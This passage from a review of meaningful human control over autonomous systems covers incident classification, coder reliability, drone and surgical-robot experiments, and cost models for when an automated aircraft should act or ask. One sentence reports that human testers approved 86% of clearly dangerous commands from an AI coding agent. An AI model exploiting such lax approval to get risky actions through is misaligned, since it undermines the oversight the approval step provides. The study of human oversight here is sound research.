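Seegert and colleagues could not tell from the recordings why the driver took over. They left out drivers' comments, which reduced one source of bias but also removed evidence about intent, and they suggest short interviews or notes in future trials. In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tracking and tracing, the two conditions for meaningful control. Behavioural records alone can show some aspects of tracking, but they cannot show tracing, because it concerns what people understand and feel responsible for. Suryana therefore combines these records with drivers' accounts, as George and colleagues did in their simulator experiment.

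An investigator can reduce the problem by recording the facts in the log before assigning a category. The operator's intent belongs in a separate field, with the evidence for it and an option to enter "unknown". Leveson and Thomas give a related rule for STPA, telling analysts to describe the actual conditions that make an action unsafe and to treat a controller's mistaken beliefs as a possible cause.

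Incidents with several causes are also hard to classify, because most counts allow only one cause per incident. In the road trial, the annotator traced a chain of causes for each event, then chose one as the primary cause. This was perception in 12 of the 30 events, planning in 8, human caution in 6, hardware in 3 and localisation (the van's estimate of its own position) in 1.

In one of the planning failures, the van was turning left when an oncoming vehicle emerged from behind a bus, too late for the van to react. The sensors had detected everything in view, so the annotator attributed the failure to the planner, which could not anticipate hidden traffic. But the team had switched off two modules for dealing with hidden road users, because one handled only pedestrians and the other was not good enough for these situations. Someone trying to improve the software would classify this as a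 planning failure, while someone assigning responsibility would also record the decision to drive without a working substitute.

### Whether coders agree

A classification is of little use for counting incidents if two people put the same incident in different categories. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) measured how consistently people used three such methods, including STAMP-CAST, which comes from the same family as STPA. Safety professionals in Australia learned the methods, used them to analyse the fatal Uber crash, and repeated the analysis four weeks later. Thirty people completed both rounds, and the researchers compared the analyses of ten of the more experienced ones.

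For STAMP-CAST, participants received a list of 17 contributing factors. They had to attach each factor to a link in a diagram of the people and organisations involved, and then choose a type of control or feedback failure. Two participants' answers typically matched 57% of the time, compared with 42% for each of the other two methods, AcciMap and AcciNet. No method reached the 80% that the researchers had set as the acceptable level.

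The experts were not much more consistent with themselves than with each other. Across the three methods, their second analysis matched their first in about 55% of cases on average, and in only 43% for the types of failure in STAMP-CAST. Part of the disagreement between experts therefore comes from categories that are hard to apply consistently, not from differences of opinion.

These results could be too optimistic, because participants did not have to find the contributing factors themselves, or too pessimistic, because most were new to the methods and had an hour for each analysis. An earlier comparison that the paper cites used four independent analyses of a South Korean ferry disaster. The analysts' lists of causes overlapped by 65% when they used STAMP-CAST and by 38% when they used AcciMap. A similar workshop test of STPA found only weak to moderate consistency when people repeated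 their own analyses.

None of these tests measured whether coders can reliably distinguish the four kinds of unsafe control action. That should be easier than tracing causes, because a log often clearly shows whether an order was missing or late. Categories that require more judgement are less promising, since Perez's two language models often gave different answers on whether technology or authority was missing. The road trial does not report a second annotator's grades.

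Rating whole systems instead of incidents is also subjective. *A Taxonomy for Improving Dialog between Autonomous Agent Developers* (Hooper, Duffy and colleagues, 2015) grades software agents from "none" to "complete" on directability, observability and transparency, and from "none" to "high" on agility, meaning how quickly an agent responds effectively to something new. Hooper and colleagues accept that grades will vary with the setting and the person giving them. One person may call an agent completely transparent because it is known to avoid obstacles, while another wants to see how it avoids them. The grades can help a developer and an interface designer discuss what they need, but they are a weak basis for comparing products.

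Raw agreement can also make a scheme look more reliable than it is. Two coders who label incidents at random, each calling 80% of them violations and 20% missed opportunities, would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them on average without having read any. A fair test would subtract the agreement expected by chance and report each question separately. In the search, coders would probably agree that B did not move, because its track is in the log. They would agree less often that the operator wanted it to move, and a single figure for the whole scheme would hide this difference.

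## What the gaps cost a mission

Two incidents in the same category can have very different consequences. If the water that C left goes unsearched for a minute, the search is hardly affected, but if it goes unsearched for an hour, the missing crew may die.

A gap can waste time, as when A inspects the yacht again, or cause damage, as when B's short cut ends in a collision. It can leave part of the task unfinished. It can also take up so much of the operator's attention that a second aircraft goes wrong meanwhile. An operator who has seen B misbehave even once may stop giving it work that it could do well.

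Simulator records show lost time, damage and unfinished work directly. Researchers usually measure workload by asking people to rate it. They often judge how much people will later rely on a system by asking whether they trust it, which is weaker evidence than what those people do on the next flight. Experimenters have rarely counted missed opportunities and violations as such, so linking their results to the two gaps takes some interpretation.

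### Less damage, longer flights

In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues describe a flight simulator experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Its 28 participants sat in a mock aircraft cabin and identified ships off a coast while an automated pilot flew. Some ships were armed, and the aircraft took damage whenever it came within their range.

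In one mode, the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and participants had to steer it around the armed ships by clicking a new destination. In the other, it stayed out of range by itself, using distance limits like those in the STARS satellite project, though participants could still redirect it.

With few, slow ships, there was almost no damage in either mode. With twice as many ships moving three times as fast, damage rose in the fixed-pattern mode but mostly stayed low when the automated pilot avoided threats itself. Missions took longer with avoidance, but results varied less between people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the middle half of the scores spanned 0.16 with the fixed pattern and 0.06 with avoidance.

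An aircraft that follows its set pattern into an armed ship's range commits a violation inside its permissions. Avoidance prevented most of these violations without needing a command, at the price of extra time. Whether that price is worth paying depends on how much a minute matters compared with the damage. The researchers gave the two equal weight, in effect scoring each mission as

score = 1 − ½(D/D_max + T/T_max)

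where D is the damage, T is the time, and D_max and T_max are the highest values that any participant recorded. Suppose avoidance cuts damage from 30% of the maximum to 10%, but lengthens the mission from 60% of the maximum to 70%. The score rises from 0.55 to 0.60. If time counted three times as much as damage, the score would fall from 0.475 to 0.45. Agbeyibor and colleagues accept that time might matter more when nobody is on board.

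The automated pilot sometimes failed to avoid armed ships. When too many were close together, no movement satisfied every limit, and the automated pilot flew on into their range without a warning. Five unusually high damage scores came from such failures, because the participants did not take over in time. Participants who experienced a failure said they trusted the automated pilot less afterwards.

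With many ships, 70% of participants correctly answered a question about the situation after flying with the fixed pattern, compared with 44% after flying with avoidance. They may have stopped following events closely with avoidance, although eye tracking showed that they looked at the display just as much. Part of the drop may also come from a harder question, because the questions differed. For one, participants had to say how many red targets had appeared. For another, used after avoidance, they had to say which quarter of the area had the fewest ships.

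*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, a companion paper by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, reports on 27 people and two further modes. In one of these, a click on the map was only a request. The automated pilot complied if it could, and otherwise displayed an alert and continued its search pattern without explaining why. People found this mode the most frustrating and clicked most often in it. It otherwise resembled the fixed-pattern mode, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of directability. But the paper compares the modes by workload, awareness and clicks, not by damage or time, so the comparison shows how refused requests affected the operator but not how they affected the mission.

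It is also unclear from this experiment whether a burdened operator gets worse results. People who found the missions more mentally demanding also took longer, with a correlation of 0.37. The paper reports this correlation as statistically significant, but it would narrowly miss the usual threshold if calculated from one total for each of the 27 people. Longer missions could also have made the work feel more demanding. Trust and awareness had no clear link with damage or mission time.

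### Labelling, approving or correcting

An operator who can't attend to everything makes different errors depending on what the system does when nobody responds. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) studied this with 41 people, who each ran four five-minute missions with four simulated drones. The drones flew themselves and photographed people on the ground. The operator had to make sure each person was correctly labeled friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose a route free of enemies for a convoy.

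Each mission used a different level of autonomy. In manual mode, the operator chose every label. In advice mode, the drone suggested a label, but the operator had to select it. In consent mode, the drone selected the label and the operator confirmed or changed it. In veto mode, the drone's label took effect at once, and the operator could correct it later.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
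| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Operators who chose a wrong route, of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In manual mode, a photograph that the operator never reaches stays unlabelled, which is a missed opportunity. In veto mode, an unchecked photograph keeps the drone's label, so a wrong label results in a violation. Operators left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected in veto mode than in any other mode.

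The most useful comparison is between advice and consent, because the operator received the same information in both and had the same power to overrule it. Consent only saved the operator the effort of selecting a label. Accuracy was four percentage points higher with consent and workload was almost seven points lower, which suggests that saving a little effort on each command can matter when there are dozens of them. The wording also differed. A drone "thinks" a target is an enemy in advice mode but has "marked" it as one in consent mode, and Rebensky and colleagues suspect that "thinks" made people doubt the drones more.

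Supervision added less to the final accuracy than readers might infer from the percentages. The drones found 24 of 26 targets and labelled 22 correctly. If the score covers all 26, an operator who did nothing in veto mode would have scored about 85%, so the average operator in that mode added about one correct target per mission.

The counts of wrong routes are too small to rank the modes. If manual and advice modes are equally likely to cause a mistake and four people each make one, all four mistakes will fall in the same mode one time in eight. The study also found no reliable difference in trust between the modes, but the researchers had excluded six people with extreme scores on trust or distrust, which may have hidden a difference.

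### One navigation program, several ways to direct it

An experiment in robotic surgery gives a clearer view of how much direction can matter, because the same program worked under several different arrangements. Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, asked 11 radiologists and two medical students to guide a thin wire through a 3D-printed model of one patient's arteries. Doctors do this to reach a blood clot that is causing a stroke. (Nikola Fischer is not the Fischer who studied AtomicOrchid.)

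A robot could push or pull the wire and turn it. The robot's navigation program had learned entirely in simulation, where it reached its target in 81% of attempts. In the printed model, it succeeded in only 23% of 200 runs. The table shows success rates for different amounts of human control, with a limit of four minutes per run.

| Arrangement | What the person controlled | Success |
|---|---|---|
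| By hand, without the robot | Everything | 100% |
| Robot without AI | Everything, from another room | 95% |
| AI advice | Everything, with suggested movements on a screen | 92–97% |
| AI turns the wire | Pushing and pulling | 92–97% |
| AI pushes and pulls the wire | Turning | 38% |
| AI takes over for a preset section | Everything else | 92% |
| AI takes over while the person holds a button | Everything else, and when to hand over | 97% |
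| AI alone | Nothing | 23% |

The AI had the same flaws in every arrangement that used it, so the large differences must come from what people could do about its mistakes. When the AI was working alone and entered a wrong branch, it could not recover. A person holding the button could let go, steer the wire out and hand control back later. Many clinicians switched the AI off near places where it tended to choose the wrong branch.

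Success also depended on which movement the person controlled. When the AI pushed the wire, it could move forward before the person had finished turning the tip towards the right branch, and it sometimes trapped the wire in the wrong one. When the AI turned the wire, the person could wait to push until the tip pointed the right way, and success was much higher. Pushing was the movement that committed the wire to a branch. For the search aircraft, this suggests that an operator should keep control of steps that are hard to undo, such as leaving a strip with little battery to spare, and can more safely delegate the rest.

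The experiment doesn't show that the AI helped anyone. People using the robot without AI succeeded 95% of the time, and sharing control with the AI was never significantly faster than working without it. The success rates for the two kinds of takeover, 97% and 92%, differ by only about two runs if each kind had half of the 78 runs. The clinicians may just have corrected a poor program's mistakes. To find out whether a flawed program helps, researchers would need people who find the task hard to do alone, or a program that is better than people at part of it.

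The clinicians also gave one wire their full attention for up to four minutes, which an operator with three aircraft could not do. Fischer and colleagues point out that their model had no blood flow and represented a single patient. Everyone worked by hand last, so practice may have improved the manual results.

### The balance of errors

Preventing violations usually means accepting more missed opportunities, and a short calculation can show when this trade-off is worthwhile. Suppose B has permission to fly across open water that the crewed helicopter may need, and crossing would save a minute. If the helicopter is going elsewhere, the operator wants B to cross, and going round wastes that minute. If the helicopter is coming, B's crossing will force it to turn away, and the search loses nine minutes.

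Let p be the chance that the operator wants the action, V the cost of a violation and M the cost of a missed opportunity. If B acts, it causes a violation with probability 1 − p, so the average cost is (1 − p)V. If B holds back, it misses an opportunity with probability p, at an average cost of pM. Acting is better when

(1 − p)V < pM, or p > V/(V + M)

With V = 9 and M = 1, the threshold is 0.9, so B should cross only if it is more than 90% sure that the operator would want it to.

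The threshold depends on the action. When A decides whether to descend to an orange object, failing to act is the worse error. Even if flying past a survivor were only nine times as bad as an unnecessary descent, the threshold would be 0.1. A single "caution" setting for the whole aircraft would therefore be wrong for at least one of these decisions.

B can also ask. Suppose a question costs c minutes in total, including the delay and the operator's attention, and the operator always answers correctly. Asking beats holding back when c < pM, and beats acting when c < (1 − p)V. It is therefore the best choice when

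c/M < p < 1 − c/V

If a question takes 0.3 minutes (18 seconds), asking is B's best choice for any p between 0.3 and about 0.97. If it takes 0.8 minutes, the range shrinks to between 0.8 and about 0.91. The range disappears when a question takes VM/(V + M), which is 0.9 minutes here. If a question takes longer than that, B should never ask, and should cross if p is above 0.9 and go round if it is below.

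Operators do not always answer correctly. If the operator approves a fraction e of unwanted actions, the average loss from asking is c + (1 − p)eV. With c = 0.3 and e = 0.1, the range of p in which asking is the best choice narrows to between about 0.63 and 0.96. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. At that rate, asking would never be the best choice for B, even if each question took 18 seconds.

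The calculation also relies on B estimating p well. If B is 95% sure that the operator wants a crossing, but operators want such crossings only 80% of the time, B will cross and lose an average of 1.8 minutes, instead of the 0.8 it would lose by going round.

### Why more vehicles make asking more expensive

An operator with several vehicles may already be busy when a question arrives. *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations* (McGuire and Monarrez, 2021), a research poster from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes observations of six operators of the ScanEagle, a small uncrewed aircraft. In simulated scenarios, the operators managed four ScanEagles while engines failed or aircraft climbed out of control. Five of the six violated airspace when managing more than one aircraft. Aircraft also collided, and operators misdiagnosed some faults and missed others. Operators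 reported tunnel vision while they dealt with a problem, and their pupils widened, a sign of mental effort, as the number of aircraft grew.

With six people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The scenarios were also severe. One made operators choose between violating airspace and recovering an aircraft, so some of the breaches may have been intentional. McGuire and Monarrez planned to compare operators with and without a supervisory software agent, but the poster includes no results for this comparison.

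Better displays and more capable drones raise the limit but don't remove it. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a mixed-reality headset display that shows the operator a miniature 3D model of the mission. Six experienced drone pilots used it to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The drones planned their own routes, but the pilots could fly one by hand or give it new waypoints, and they had to help when a drone lost its satellite signal.

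| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection points covered per drone in seven minutes | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Total covered, of 532 | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of drones' status, from 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload rating, from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Coverage per drone fell at 15 drones at least partly because there were too few points to cover, so the drop may not show that the pilot was overloaded. Fifteen drones covering 39.6 points each would have needed 594 points, but there were only 532. The drop in awareness is more informative because it happened between 5 and 10 drones, when coverage per drone had barely changed. A mission can therefore look productive while its operator is losing track of which drones are in trouble.

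Pilots directed the drones less as the fleet grew. One said that with few drones he changed waypoints to finish the smaller buildings first, but with a large fleet he only tried to keep everything safe. He could still change waypoints with the large fleet, but he didn't have enough attention left to do it.

Xu and colleagues estimated the limit with a measure called fan-out, which is the average time between a drone's requests for attention divided by the average time each request takes. In early trials, a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds at a time, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. The researchers treat this as an upper bound because real flights would have radio delays and less reliable drones.

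Waiting becomes a problem well before the fleet reaches that number. A standard queueing model gives a rough estimate of the wait, assuming that drones need help at random times, the time to help varies randomly around its average, and the operator helps one drone at a time. With the FleetScape figures, a drone would wait an average of 11 seconds for the operator to become free in a fleet of 5, 39 seconds in a fleet of 10 and 104 seconds in a fleet of 15.

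If B had to wait that long while circling, and its question took another 9 seconds to answer, asking would take about 0.3 minutes with 5 drones and 0.8 with 10, the two figures used in the earlier calculation. With 15 drones, asking would take almost two minutes, and B should not ask. This estimate leaves out the delay that B's question causes for other drones. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) looked for ways to shorten such waits.

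Brinkmann reports in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the number of aircraft one operator can safely manage depends on what the operator has to do for each one. An operator who only has to restart each drone after charging can manage many more than one who has to land each drone after an engine failure. Brinkmann also reports that tests at NASA's Langley centre pointed to problems above four aircraft per operator.

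### Reducing both errors at once

Changing B's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better direction can reduce both by giving B information that distinguishes wanted actions from unwanted ones.

Suppose B could take its short cut on 100 occasions during a season of searches, and the operator would want it to on 66 of them. B can only guess the helicopter's plans from its current heading. This makes B confident enough to cross on 50 occasions, but 4 of those crossings are unwanted. It goes round on the other 50, although the operator would have wanted it to cross on 20 of them. Now suppose the operator can mark the water that the helicopter will need next. The table compares possible results, still counting nine minutes for a violation and one for a miss.

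| Arrangement | Violations | Missed opportunities | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B guesses from the helicopter's heading | 4 | 20 | 56 |
| B never crosses | 0 | 66 | 66 |
| B always crosses | 34 | 0 | 306 |
| The operator marks the helicopter's water | 1 | 2 | 11 |

A more cautious B has no violations but loses more time overall, and a bolder one does far worse. Marking the water reduces both errors because B can tell most of the occasions apart. The marking saves 45 minutes over the 100 occasions, so it is worthwhile if it adds less than 27 seconds per occasion to the search. One mark could also serve several aircraft and decisions, whereas B would have to ask its question again each time.

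These figures are invented, and a new control will not always bring such gains. In the MIT experiment, for example, adjustable goal weights did not significantly improve the main performance measures. A control helps most when operators have important information that the software lacks, and can pass it on quickly.

### Small samples and simulators

The experiments differ in how directly they measured the cost of a gap.

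| Experiment | People | From records or observation | From ratings, interviews or physical signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agbeyibor and colleagues | 28 | Damage, mission time | Trust |
| Rebensky and colleagues | 41 | Correct labels, wrong routes, extra photographs | Workload, stress, trust |
| Fischer and colleagues, on surgery | 13 | Success, time, wrong branches | Workload, ease of use |
| McGuire and Monarrez | 6 | Airspace violations, collisions | Mental effort |
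| Xu and colleagues | 6 | Points covered, answers about the situation | Workload |

The evidence is weakest on whether operators rely less on a system after it fails. Rebensky's team measured distrust of the drones by counting the extra photographs that operators took themselves, but none of these studies reports how much work people delegated before and after a failure. Agbeyibor's participants said their trust had fallen, which may have been a sensible response to an automated pilot that failed without warning.

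All five experiments used simulations or a physical model. The surgical program's success rate fell from 81% in simulation to 23% in a plastic artery, which shows that a simulated success rate can be a very poor guide to physical performance. Drones that respond perfectly to every command in a simulator could also do much worse outside it.

Field evidence is scarcer still. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) studied real delivery drones in upstate New York, but it covered only two pilots and 19 flights, three of which used high autonomy. Its statistical power for measures of the drones' performance was between 0.08 and 0.24, meaning that a study this small would detect a real effect of the size observed between 8% and 24% of the time. The high-autonomy flights also followed straight routes in lighter headwinds, while the others followed large loops, so even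 a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to autonomy.

Few studies change only what operators can direct. Most compare levels of autonomy, which also differ in how much work the machine does, what people see and how long they have to respond. A cleaner test would give all operators the same aircraft, software and mission, but let only half of them mark the helicopter's water. If half of the operators without this option committed a violation, and a quarter of those with it did, researchers would need about 116 people, 58 in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly three times as many people as in the largest of these experiments.
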